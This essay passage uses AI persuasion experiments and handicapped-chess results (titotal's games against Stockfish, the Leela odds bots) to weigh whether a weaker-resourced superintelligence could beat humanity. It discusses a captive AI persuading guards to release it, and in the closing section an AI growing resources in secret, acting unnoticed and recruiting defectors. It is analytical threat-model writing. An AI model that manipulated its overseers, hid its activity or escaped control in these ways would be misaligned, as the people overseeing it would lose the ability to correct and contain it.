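All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for the coaching, practised against the AI that had beaten them, and still lost. No individual human persuader in these first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders.

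But the lead vanished when the researchers slowed the AI down. Without limits, it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When held to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. So these systems won by writing more in less time, like Vinge's captive, whose only advantage was speed. Captors control the channel and could take that advantage away, which supports Armstrong's proposal to limit the length of conversations. A superintelligence might also choose its words better, and a speed limit wouldn't help against that.

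The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Participants were giving up real money, but at most £1 each.

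Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, gave 14,779 British adults the chance to sign a real petition under their own names. A short conversation with an AI system raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. Opinions moved most among people who had not already supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who had.

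### From a changed opinion to a broken rule

No participant in these experiments was asked to break a rule. They had no duty to keep their opinions or their pound, and nobody had warned them that the other party was dangerous and wanted something from them. A guard would have a duty to refuse, would have been warned, and could lose a job or go to prison for giving in. Moving someone 13 points along a scale of agreement with a tax or transport policy is very different from getting them to open a door they have promised to keep shut.

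In the petition experiments, success at changing opinions had almost no correlation with success at getting signatures, and it may predict even less about serious misconduct. A system's score on a test of political persuasion, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence about its chances with a guard. The finding about existing supporters is more worrying. If this carries over to guards, the greatest risk is a guard who already half believes that the captive should go free, because that guard would need only a little encouragement to act.

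Some of the usual reassurances about AI persuasion also apply poorly to a prison. Researchers point out that it's hard to get people to talk to a chatbot for 14 minutes without paying them, but captors who want work from a system will pay people to talk to it, perhaps every day for years. The fading of persuasion over time also matters much less if a guard can do something irreversible within the hour than it does in an election campaign, where voters have to stay persuaded until polling day.

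Average effects can also hide the risk. Suppose that one guard in a thousand would give in, and that a thousand guards each had the power to release the system. If their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would release it would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If the same guards worked in 500 fixed pairs and both members of a pair had to agree, each pair would fail with a probability of one in a million, and the chance that any pair failed would drop to about one in 2,000. This assumes that partners fail independently. But an argument that persuades one guard may also persuade the other, and at Clinton a tailor-shop employee and an officer both failed during the same escape.

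## Can an amateur beat Stockfish with an extra queen?

We learn little from escape records about how much skill it takes to make up for a given disadvantage, because nobody can measure a prisoner's skill and a prison's security on the same scale. Chess players can at least try to measure this by taking a piece off the board, playing some games and counting the wins.

In 2023, titotal tested this against Stockfish 14 on Lichess, a free chess site whose board editor lets anyone remove pieces and play the computer from the resulting position. titotal had a rating of about 1100, according to an online calculator that converts Lichess ratings. The engine played at level 8, the strongest setting, which gave it a search depth of 22 moves and one second to think.

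| Handicap | Games | Result | Equivalent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | "A few" | Lost them all | – |
| Rook | About 50 | First draw after about 20, first win after about 50 | 2750 |
| Two bishops | 4 described | Two wins, two losses | 3549 |
| Queen | 10 | One loss | 3900 |

The last column is titotal's estimate of the rating a player would need to do as well against Stockfish from a level start. The figure for rook odds looks slightly low, since by the Elo formula a 2% score against an engine rated 3549 implies a rating of about 2870. With an extra rook, then, an amateur did roughly as well as Carlsen at his peak would do without one. With an extra queen, the same amateur did better than any human could expect to do in a level game. One LessWrong commenter had guessed that titotal would have a 1% chance at queen odds.

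These samples are small. Nine wins in ten games are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 55% to more than 99%, and two in four with almost any rate. titotal also gained practice over the fifty games at rook odds, and stopping the count at the first win tends to overstate a player's win rate. titotal gives the engine's thinking time but not their own, which matters because an amateur blunders much less without a clock running. But the one-second limit doesn't explain the queen-odds result, because titotal also won easily against the site's analysis board, which searches deeper and for longer.

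### Trading down

titotal won with a simple method, avoiding clever tactics and trying to trade pieces at every opportunity. titotal also checked each move for unprotected pieces, forks (one enemy piece attacking two at once) and pins (where a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it).

An even trade removes the same number of points from both sides, so at queen odds the gap stays at 9 points while the totals shrink. If each side has lost x points,

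ratio of material = (39 − x) / (30 − x) = 1 + 9 / (30 − x)

which grows with x. The amateur's surplus starts at 30%. Once all the bishops and knights have gone, the count is 27 against 18, a surplus of 50%. If the rooks go too, it is 17 against 8, and the amateur has more than twice as much as the engine.

Trades also remove the pieces Stockfish needs to trap its opponent's pieces and recover. titotal often fell for tricks and sometimes lost several pawns or a whole piece, but in all but one game Stockfish had too few pieces left to make up the full deficit. titotal lost that game by blundering the extra queen.

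### Why a rook helped less than two bishops

When titotal moved from two-bishop odds to rook odds, an even score turned into about twenty straight losses, even though a rook is usually valued at 5 points, only one less than two bishops. The eventual win came from a lucky opening with many even trades, which led to an endgame two pawns ahead.

A rook starts in the corner behind its own pawns and is most useful late in the game. Until then the amateur is effectively playing Stockfish on equal terms, and by the time the rook comes out, most of the lead has gone. In one game titotal was still nominally 3 points ahead, with an extra pawn and a rook against a knight. titotal saw that the knight threatened to fork king and rook. Only one rook move would have kept the lead, but titotal moved the rook to a different square that looked safe. A knight check then forced the king to a square where a bishop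 could attack king and rook together.

The usual values are also wrong for this purpose. In *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a post on the website of the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman argues that they are endgame values and don't apply to the starting position. Counting the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1, he values a missing knight at about 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 or slightly more, and a queen at 8. Two bishops are therefore worth 7, much closer to a queen than to a rook. titotal's results fit this scale: no wins at a handicap of 3, about 2% at 4, 50% at 7, and 90% at 8.

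So extra material helps a player only as much as they can bring it into play before the better player takes it. Premise 5 of the argument for catastrophe includes the same condition, because the superintelligence has to make its gains before people can use their head start.

### Why a handicap is worth more to a better player

A piece is also worth more to someone who knows what to do with it. titotal quotes an older comment in which Kaufman estimates who could give a knight to whom and still have an even match:

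| Player giving the knight | Even match for | Worth of the knight in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 (Kaufman) | 1800 | 600 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 |

Kaufman thought the figure rose to about 1,000 points when the player receiving the knight was near the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster, and fell to perhaps 50 among average eight-year-olds. Weak players often lose pieces by mistake, so a knight's lead may last only a few moves. This is why titotal's father could play without a queen and often beat titotal as a child, while Stockfish, a far stronger player, couldn't do the same against titotal as an adult. A perfect player who started a knight ahead would presumably win every game, however skilled the opponent.

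Other players' experience fits this. One LessWrong commenter, rated around 2100 on Lichess in fast games, beat a later version of Stockfish at rook odds on the first try.

### The conclusion against Miles

titotal turned the result against Robert Miles's view that there is no point in discussing the details of a fight with a superior opponent. As titotal reconstructs that view, a mind so far above ours would find a plan good enough to overcome any shortage of resources, much as a grandmaster would against a small child who barely knows the rules. But the same reasoning would make it "obvious" that Stockfish beats an 1100-rated player at queen odds, and it didn't. titotal concluded that some level of imbalance will always make the task "just too damn difficult, no matter how high the intelligence". If so, people might also defeat a hostile superintelligence with the help of an AI that was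 less intelligent but under their control.

titotal didn't claim to know what would count as an extra queen in a war with an AI, and wrote that the games tell us very little about it. An advantage of 30% in population would certainly not be enough, since human generals have won battles against much larger armies. titotal also granted that secrecy, betrayal and new technology, which chess lacks, would all favour the more intelligent side, though the imbalance in resources could be far larger than a queen as well.

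An earlier forum post used arithmetic alone to reach a similar conclusion about AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind engine that learnt chess by playing against itself and beat Stockfish in 2017. The post put AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and, following Kaufman, valued a pawn at about 200 rating points. If a queen is worth ten pawns, AlphaZero without one should play like someone rated 3500 − 10 × 200 = 1500. A grandmaster rated 2500 would be 1,000 points ahead, with an expected score of 99.7%, so the post forecast that grandmasters would reliably crush it.

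We can test this method against titotal's games. It predicts that Stockfish without its queen should play at about 1550, so an 1100-rated amateur should score about 7% against it, but titotal scored about 90%. When Stockfish gives up two bishops, counted as 6 pawns, the method predicts that the amateur will score less than one point in a thousand games, but titotal scored two points in four. A fixed number of rating points per pawn clearly doesn't work over such a wide gap in skill. The direction of the error is odd, because on Kaufman's account extra material should be worth less than usual to an amateur, and here it was worth far more. One explanation is that Stockfish is unusually bad at playing without a queen.

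### An engine that expects perfect replies

Commenters on LessWrong suspected this as soon as the post appeared. The essayist Gwern pointed out that developers tune chess engines on normal games, in which neither side starts without a queen. Stockfish therefore faced positions it had not been tuned for, while titotal could play ordinary chess with an extra piece. Someone replied that Stockfish must evaluate many positions in which it is a queen down, if only to avoid them. Gwern answered that a starting position with one piece missing is still very different from anything competent play would produce.

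A commenter called lc thought the problem was "much worse than this", because Stockfish has no model of its opponent's weaknesses. It uses minimax play, which means choosing the move that is best against a perfect reply. The alternative is exploitative play, which means choosing the move that is best against the mistakes this opponent is likely to make. If e(r) is how good the position is for the engine after the opponent's reply r, and p(r) is the probability that this opponent will choose r, the two methods score a move differently:

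minimax value = the lowest e(r) among all the replies

exploitative value = the sum of p(r) × e(r) over all the replies

Suppose an engine is 8 pawns behind. A quiet move keeps it at −8 whatever the opponent does. Another move sets a trap. The right reply wins a further pawn and leaves the engine at −9, but the natural reply loses a rook and leaves the engine at −4. Under minimax, the trap is worth −9, so the engine plays the quiet move. But if an amateur falls for the trap 40% of the time, its exploitative value is 0.6 × (−9) + 0.4 × (−4) = −7, which is better than −8. The trap is the better move against any opponent who would fall for it more than 20% of the time.

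Minimax play, which assumes the opponent will reply perfectly, does an engine little harm in a level game, because a strong opponent would see through a trap and a weak one will lose anyway. It hurts much more when the engine is a queen down, since every line loses against perfect replies and only the opponent's mistakes can save the game. One commenter described how Stockfish's king often runs away in a lost endgame because that delays checkmate for as long as theoretically possible. This makes the win easier for a human who doesn't know how to finish, since the king no longer helps the defence.

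Strong humans who give odds, by contrast, keep pieces on the board, complicate the position and wait for errors. The grandmaster Aman Hambleton reached a rating of 2100 on Chess.com while deliberately giving up his queen for a pawn in the first few moves of every game. This was easier than true queen odds, because he got a pawn and usually left the opponent's king misplaced, and the games were fast enough for the clock to help him. But his opponents were much better players than titotal. In 2024 Kaufman estimated that Carlsen, playing Black without a queen, would be an even match for someone rated about 1400 in games of 10 minutes a side plus 10 seconds a move. If that is right, Carlsen should do better against an 1100-rated amateur than Stockfish did, despite being some 700 points weaker in normal chess. The ratings come from different scales, so the comparison is rough, but the difference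 in scales is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

titotal had half seen the problem. After the long struggle at rook odds, the post remarks that a grandmaster might outperform the engine there, by thinking psychologically and picking traps that an amateur would miss.

### What survives the objection

If the objection is right, each of titotal's results is only a lower bound on what skill can do at that handicap, as Gwern put it. An engine that played for its opponent's mistakes might have won many of the games Stockfish lost at queen odds and two-bishop odds, so we can't infer from them that a queen is enough for an amateur to beat superhuman play. The results at rook and knight odds are more secure, because Stockfish won nearly all of those games despite an unsuitable style, and a better-suited engine is unlikely to have done worse. The experiment's most secure finding is therefore that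 an extra rook isn't enough for an amateur to win, although the experiment is famous for a different result.

Another commenter argued that titotal, a general intelligence, chose a plan to suit the handicap, while Stockfish played as if it had all its pieces. A superintelligence would presumably notice that it was short of resources and change its approach. If this flexibility helped titotal, people would need a larger advantage against a superintelligence than the experiment suggests.

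Later reviews of titotal's post on LessWrong were harsher. One reviewer called its main empirical result "severely undermined", because engines trained to play without a queen had since proved far stronger at it than Stockfish. Another had predicted that Stockfish's minimax play, which assumes the opponent will find the best replies, would prove a bigger weakness than its unfamiliarity with such positions. This reviewer could not tell from the history of those engines which had mattered more, because their training addressed both.

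The general conclusion still holds because it never depended on Stockfish. The lone-king example already refutes the strong claim. It also refutes the inference that titotal attributes to Miles, because whether the stronger player wins depends on the size of the handicap. A third reviewer objected that this was obvious without an experiment. That may be true, but anyone who accepts it has to discuss the details that Miles thought pointless.

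The games don't affect the middle claim, about the disadvantages of real AI systems, because they can't show that even a missing queen is too large a handicap for skill to overcome. Gwern suggested a cleaner way to measure how thinking trades off against material, at least for minimax play. Stockfish would play itself with a piece missing from one side, and the test would measure how much extra thinking time that side needs to make the match even. This would be easy to run over thousands of games, but it would leave out the human mistakes that a player without a queen has to rely on.

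## How large a handicap can a specially trained engine overcome?

Testing how much titotal's wins owed to Stockfish's style required an engine built to play without some of its pieces. Volunteers around Leela Chess Zero began building such engines in about late 2023. Their bots play on Lichess, where one gives up a knight, one a rook, one a queen, one a queen in return for a knight, and one various combinations of pieces. Kaufman runs the bots on his home computers. Leela Chess Zero reported that by December 2025 people had played just over a million games against the bots, about 698,000 at queen odds.

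### How the bots work

Leela combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search explores possible continuations, adding one position (a "node") at a time. At each step it follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average estimate for the positions the search has already reached through that move, and P is the network's probability for the move. N is the number of times the search has visited the current position, n is the number of those visits that went through this move, and c is a constant. Early on, the second term steers the search towards plausible moves that it has hardly tried. As n grows, that term shrinks and the choice depends mainly on Q. The same rule picks the opponent's moves, with positions evaluated from the opponent's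 point of view, so a long search ends up close to minimax play.

For roughly the first year, the odds bots were ordinary versions of Leela with a setting called contempt, which adjusts the estimated chances of a win, draw or loss as though the opponent were weaker than Leela. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* lists a contempt of 450, which corresponds to an opponent rated 450 points below Leela.

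In 2024 the team began training networks specifically for odds chess. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how Leela with contempt played knight-odds games against an engine that imitated strong humans, and how the team retrained the network on those games. Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that the imitators were at first networks such as Maia, which had learnt from human games. Because the team started from networks that already played well, each odds network took between 100,000 and about 500,000 games to train, whereas training one from nothing would have taken millions.

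Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of the games, explained in the same thread that the two sides never swap colours. The new network therefore learns to predict odds play from one colour and human play from the other, and the search can look for moves that humans are likely to miss.

But searching for longer could make the bots worse. The team had to stop the search at about 800 nodes a move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. Beyond that, the search found the correct replies to the bots' own traps, and the bots went back to playing like ordinary engines.

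Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, describes the solution, which the bots adopted in February 2025. Where it is the opponent's turn, the search follows the usual rule only for a set number of visits. It then freezes the proportions in which it has tried the replies, and from then on picks replies at random in those proportions:

probability of a reply = visits to that reply at the freeze / total visits at the freeze

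In the earlier example, a trap was worth −7 to an engine because the opponent fell for it 40% of the time, while a quiet move was worth −8. Suppose that at the freeze, 40% of the visits have gone to the mistake and 60% to the right reply, which leaves the engine at −9. In an ordinary search, later visits would go mostly to the right reply, the average would fall towards −9, and the engine would abandon the trap. With the proportions frozen, the average stays near −7, and the engine uses the extra visits to work out what to do after each reply.

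Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Nodes searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Against humans online, the change gained the bots about 150 rating points. Freezing the replies early also caused blunders, so later versions divide their effort between ordinary search and the frozen proportions. Mcgowan reported in December 2025 that a long enough search still led the bots to abandon their tricks.

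### Playing for mistakes

The Lichess post *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the bots' style using rock-paper-scissors. Choosing each throw at random with equal chances gives an opponent nothing to exploit, but it also gains no advantage over someone who always throws rock. Always throwing paper beats that player but risks them noticing and switching to scissors. Leela takes a similar risk. In one of the post's examples, it retreats a knight to avoid a trade, a move that a player of its own strength would probably punish.

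Avoiding trades is the reverse of titotal's method, and it works for the same reason. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, points out that it is better to be behind 9 to 8 than 5 to 4. He therefore thinks that avoiding trades is right against engines too, not just against people.

Leela also aims for unfamiliar pawn structures, where human experience is less useful. When it gives a queen for a knight, it often tries to reach a closed position, where locked pawns leave the human no obvious way through. The human may have to give back some material to make progress.

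An old position from a game by the Soviet program Kaissa shows how specially trained odds bots differ from ordinary engines. Black can either give up a rook for nothing or move the king and allow a forced checkmate that starts with a sacrifice. Posters in a thread about one of the odds matches noted that ordinary engines give up the rook because that holds out longer against perfect play. In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, Kaufman (2024) said he would move the king without hesitation, because anyone would take the rook but even a grandmaster might miss the mate. He would rather have a 1% chance of saving the game than a 0.001% chance, and he said the odds bots excel at finding such chances.

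One weakness of this style is that Leela often allows a draw by repetition while it is still far behind. Pablo Restrepo, an amateur rated about 2080 on Lichess, posted three draws at rook odds from a single night. In two of them he locked the pawns and moved his king back and forth between two squares for dozens of moves. He was a rook up throughout but never came close to using it.

### Results

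The table lists the main results from Leela's side. A time control of 3'+2" means three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move. Games of about a minute are called bullet, three to five minutes blitz, ten to fifteen minutes rapid, and an hour or more classical. These limits matter mainly to the human, because Leela usually takes a second or two per move.

| Handicap | Opponent | When | Time control | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's score |
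|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara (contempt only) | Mar 2024 | Fast, mostly 3'+2" | 2, 2, 6 | 30% |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | Autumn 2024 | 15'+10" | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | Dec 2024 | 3'+2" | 6, 4, 0 | 80% |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | Dec 2024 | Slower games | 0, 3, 1 | 38% |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | Jan 2025 | 60'+30" | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana | Jan 2025 | 3'+2" | 8, 1, 0 | 94% |
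| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | May 2025 | 3'+2" | 13, 2, 1 | 88% |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Mid-2025 | 3'+2" | 7, 5, 2 | 68% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Feb–Dec 2025 | Mostly 3'+2" | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | Nov 2025 | 90'+30" | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |
| Queen for knight | Felix Xie | Mar 2026 | 3'+1" | 32 points to 25 | 56% |
| Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong | Mar 2026 | 3'+1" | 14 points to 20 | 41% |
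| Queen | Players rated over 3000 | Nov 2024–Jan 2025 | 1'+0" | 338, 50, 58 | 81% |
| Queen | Hikaru Nakamura | By mid-2025 | Bullet | Drawn match | 50% |

Specialised training made a large difference. Before it, the contempt-only bot did well against ordinary visitors, scoring 1,034.5 points from 1,123 games without its queenside knight, by grandmaster Matthew Sadler's count. But Navara, one of the world's leading grandmasters, beat it easily. Nine months later, Liang couldn't win any of ten games at 3'+2" against the specialised network. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes Liang and Navara as almost identically rated. Lenderman's match was unofficial, but the best previous result at that time control by an engine giving a knight to grandmasters was Komodo's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches.

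Benjamin, a former US champion, played Leela eight times over three days and won the first two games. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), Kaufman says that the team raised Leela's search limit from 20,000 nodes to 30,000 after the first day, and that Leela had the better score from then on. He acknowledges that this might have been coincidence, which is sensible given that only five games remained.

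Nakamura, who has long been among the world's best blitz players, won his first game at knight odds and later lost ten in a row. He still did better than his peers. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that other players in the world top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win. Nakamura then tried rook odds and had White in eight of the fourteen games. He lost again, and the larger handicap helped him less than he had expected.

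The queen-for-knight games came from a public challenge. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The time limit was at first three minutes per player with no added time, or something similar. After 300 games the bot had scored over 86% against the strong players, so he allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Xiong, rated over 2700 in blitz, lost more games than he won on his first day but later took the prize. Xie, an international master, was the only other player to come close.

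On 21 March 2026 Kaufman opened a similar challenge at two-knight odds, a slightly larger handicap, with the time control back at three minutes per player and no increment. To win, a challenger would need to be ahead overall and have at least ten wins. Kaufman expected this would probably take another player of about Xiong's strength.

### The Jerusalem event

Most of these games were fast, casual or both. The Jerusalem event was a stricter test. The games were long, wins and draws earned prize money, and the players mostly used real boards at a chess club, where cheating would have been difficult. Their ratings from FIDE, the international chess federation, ranged from about 1900 to 2463. Leela ran on Kaufman's computers, played up to a dozen games at once and moved at blitz speed.

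Leela scored 22 points from its 31 games at rook odds, or 71%. Solving the Elo formula for the rating difference gives

difference = 400 × log10(0.71 / 0.29) ≈ 155

The average opponent was rated 2166, so Leela's performance rating, the rating its results imply, was 2166 + 155 = 2321. That would meet the rating requirement for FIDE master, a title below international master. With so few games, the figure is uncertain by more than 100 points either way. Leela's true performance may also have been higher, because its opponents were young and young players often improve faster than their ratings.

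Leela performed better against stronger opponents, with a performance rating of 2417 in 17 games against titled players. Kaufman attributes this to draws. Leela plays as though its opponent is strong enough to score 50% at the handicap, so it often allows an early repetition if the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on, which gives Leela more chances.

Lichess calculates a player's accuracy by comparing their moves with Stockfish's. No human won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%. Some players lost with 90% to 92%, and some drew with up to 94%. Kaufman concluded that winning with an extra rook requires near-perfect play. Leela usually reduced its deficit gradually until the human made one serious error that made the game close, and then won through the human's smaller errors.

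Humans won only five games, and the measure partly explains the pattern. It penalises moves according to how much they reduce the chance of winning, so a player who gets far ahead and stays there scores highly without finding difficult moves. Still, players who scored 92% and lost had made few serious mistakes by ordinary standards. The winners used much the same plan as titotal, looking for ways to simplify into an endgame where their extra material would decide the game.

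From this event and earlier games, Kaufman estimated the ratings at which a human would score 50%. In classical games, he put this at about 2400 FIDE for rook odds, the level of a typical international master, and about 2600 for knight odds, the level of a strong grandmaster. A human needs about 100 points more if the players have only 45 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, or if they play Fischer Random, which shuffles the pieces on the back row and so makes memorised openings useless. For two-knight odds he guessed about 2000, although Leela's performance rating over five games was only 1743.

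The estimate for knight odds rests on very little classical play. Benjamin, rated 2473, won his match before search-contempt existed. Leela played only two games at knight odds in Jerusalem, and won both.

### How much thinking time is worth

At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was 2909 in blitz against top-50 grandmasters and 2321 in Jerusalem, where the humans had more time. Leela moved quickly in both settings, so Kaufman attributed the difference of about 600 points to the humans' extra time. People usually put the gap between blitz and classical play at about 500 points, and he suggested that odds chess widens it.

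The gap of 600 compares very different groups of players, and Leela tends to perform better against stronger players. Counting only the titled players in Jerusalem shrinks the gap to 2909 − 2417 = 492, about the usual figure. So there is good evidence that time matters a great deal, but only weak evidence that it matters more at odds than in ordinary chess.

Other results also suggest that humans do better with more time. Liang scored 20% at 3'+2" and 62.5% in his slower games, though he played only four of those. Kaufman thought a game of 10'+5" would be about even for Nakamura at knight odds. If so, roughly tripling his time would raise his score from 12.5% to 50%, a gain of about 340 rating points. At queen odds, even the best players needed an extra second per move, or a second minute on the clock, to finish ahead in bullet. Kaufman, a 78-year-old grandmaster, generally loses to the queen-odds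 bot in blitz and beats it in rapid.

A trap works only if the opponent overlooks something, and players overlook less when they have more time. Games against these bots are also long. Beating the queen-for-knight bot took more than 70 moves on average, so one extra second per move adds more than a minute to a three-minute game.

The chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that fast games prove little, because people make "dumb errors of blindness" in them. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, accepted that the bots would perform several hundred points worse at long time controls, but said it was hard to persuade titled players to play that long for a modest prize. He also thought that a strong grandmaster at 3'+1" plays about as well as someone rated 2200 at 30'+10". If so, a bot's blitz result against a grandmaster is a fair guide to how it would do in a slower game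 against a good club player. He added that most losses involve both blunders and being outplayed, though at queen odds there is usually a fairly obvious blunder.

### Where the engine stops winning

The handicap at which the bots break even depends on the human's rating and clock. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, published under a pseudonym, maps this relationship using games downloaded from the bot that gives odds of two or more pieces. It sorts the games by handicap, time control and Lichess rating. The handicaps range from two knights to a queen and both rooks.

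The author didn't find the bot invincible, and compared playing it to playing while tired. Each loss seemed to come from an avoidable blunder, yet the bot overcame its disadvantage more often than not. But at some handicaps even a near-beginner can win. One commenter, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, gave up on queen odds after losing several times. The commenter then played the bot without its bishops and knights, and won after nine games and one accidental stalemate.

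Those four pieces are worth 13 points on the scale in Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), but their number also matters. Without them, Leela has only a queen and two rooks besides its king and pawns. The beginner had few threats left to check for on each move after trading off one of these three. The commenter expected to lose to a bot playing without its queen and one knight, a 12-point handicap, because that bot would have two more pieces to make threats with.

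Several biases distort this data, and the author thinks that on balance they flatter Leela:

- People who start winning consistently stop playing or choose a smaller advantage, while people who keep losing often carry on.
- Leela moves quickly, so its opponents tend to speed up and play worse than they would against a human.
- The games are unrated and a rematch is always available, so people may resign positions that they could still save.
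- One user with more than a thousand games produced a spike in the results for players rated 1400 to 1499.

For each handicap, the author fitted a curve to the results to estimate the rating at which a human would have a 50% chance of winning. These estimates were probably a couple of hundred points too high. The data also included too few strong players at the smallest handicaps, so the estimates there relied on extrapolation. Jerusalem had fewer of these problems because its players had a fixed number of games and played for money, but it covered only a few handicaps.

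### How the forecasts did

Before these bots existed, most people expected far less. Joshi notes that until 2023 even the best engines couldn't consistently beat players rated above 2000 FIDE at these odds. According to a July 2025 post in the thread *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded*, the team had first hoped that the bot would be competitive when it gave a knight to players rated about 2400 in Lichess blitz. By then it was easily beating such players while giving them two knights.

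The arithmetic forecast about AlphaZero put an engine without its queen at about 1500. By December 2025, Kaufman thought a human needed to be close to international master strength, some 900 points higher, just to break even with the queen-odds bot in blitz. The forecast's other prediction, that grandmasters would crush such an engine, may still hold in slow games, but in bullet even players rated above 3000 on Lichess scored only 19%.

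In a 2025 online discussion of AI safety, one commenter guessed that people would still reliably beat an engine at queen odds even if its training cost trillions of dollars. A much cheaper bot was already beating most people who played it at those odds. The guess could still be right about masters with an hour on the clock, but the commenter set no such condition. Like titotal, the commenter was using queen odds as an example of an advantage too large for any skill to overcome.

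### The strong claim and titotal's conclusion

None of this supports the strong claim that enough intelligence overcomes any starting disadvantage. A lone king can't win, and a bot that starts without a queen can win only if its opponent makes a mistake. In classical games, the bot seems unable to overcome a rook handicap against players rated above about 2400. That limit isn't final, because Leela used very little of the time available, and with search-contempt it plays better when it searches more. But there must be some limit, since some handicaps leave too few pieces to set any traps.

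titotal's general conclusion, that some imbalance will always be too large, therefore survives. The estimate of where that point lies does not. An extra queen was enough for titotal against Stockfish, but against a bot built to exploit mistakes it often isn't enough for a master in blitz. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* recommends the bots to people who assume that structural advantages usually outweigh intelligence, and for that purpose they are a much better demonstration than titotal's games.

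The handicap the bot could overcome also grew quickly. In March 2024 a leading grandmaster with an extra knight beat it comfortably. Little more than a year later, players of that class were scoring 4% against it in blitz at the same odds, so a handicap measured as safe in early 2024 would soon have been too small. The engine was already far stronger than any human at ordinary chess, and nearly all of the gain came from a handful of volunteers making it better at using its opponents' weaknesses.

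Kaufman expects engines to improve faster at handicapped chess than at ordinary chess, but the LeelaPieceOdds analysis predicts only a moderate improvement. This might come from more computing power or from studying each opponent's past games, since the bots currently exploit mistakes that people make on average.

More time is also an effective defence for the humans. By Kaufman's figures, having an hour and a half instead of three minutes is worth about 600 rating points at rook odds, four times what the bots gained from search-contempt. A material advantage that looks far too small in blitz can be enough for a player who has time to check each move.

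## How does a real conflict differ from a chess game?

Extra time helps a human against Leela because the engine has to wait its turn, however fast it thinks, whereas a real conflict has no turns. Commenters on titotal's post raised this and many other differences, and some thought the differences made handicapped chess useless as evidence.

### Differences said to favour the AI

One commenter pointed out that without turns, a fast enough AI could make a thousand moves for each human one. It would then get about eleven months of thought while its opponents sleep for eight hours. But it would have to wait as long as anybody else for a lorry to arrive or for someone to answer an email. Speed therefore helps it most in contests inside computers, such as breaking into a network, and least where it needs physical work or people's cooperation. In both kinds of contest, humans lose the defence that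 worked against Leela, because the AI can also use the time they spend checking each step.

In a real conflict, either side can also build more resources, whereas chess pieces mostly just disappear. Another commenter expected a clever but weak side to gather resources in secret until it no longer had a handicap. Suppose people start with a million times as much as the AI. If the AI doubles its resources every month while theirs hardly change, it catches up in 20 months, since 2^20 is about a million. If both sides double at the same rate, it never catches up. Growth therefore helps the AI only if better thinking makes its resources grow faster than people's and nobody interrupts.

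Growing also leaves a player exposed. *TextCraft* (Artiles, Sinha et al., 2026) describes a strategy game for language models in which every worker a player builds delays the next soldier. In two-against-two games, the strongest team did badly when its members could chat, because they agreed to save up for an expansion while their armies fell behind. When the researchers deleted that agreement from the conversation and replayed three games, the team won all three. An AI that put everything into growth would be similarly vulnerable until the growth made it stronger, so it would need its opponents not to notice.

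Chess players see the whole board and know that they are playing, but people might well not know that a conflict with an AI had begun. One commenter asked why an AI that couldn't win openly wouldn't wait until it could. Another found it implausible that a very intelligent but weak AI would go to war with humanity, since a human in its place would have the sense not to. On this view, the AI in titotal's example, which faces all the world's militaries, has already made a serious mistake.

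The AI's ability to act unnoticed seems to me the most important difference in its favor, because people can't use their superior resources against a threat they haven't noticed. But people can hide things from the AI too. They own the computers it runs on and may be reading what it writes, and it may not know which of its messages they check.

In a real conflict, people can change sides, which chess pieces never do. Commenters listed alliances and deception among the first things a clever but weak player would try, and the prisoners at Clinton escaped with the help of a tailor-shop employee. Such defections favour the AI if it is more persuasive or can pay more. But it would have to recruit from among the people it was fighting, and they could recruit AI systems too.

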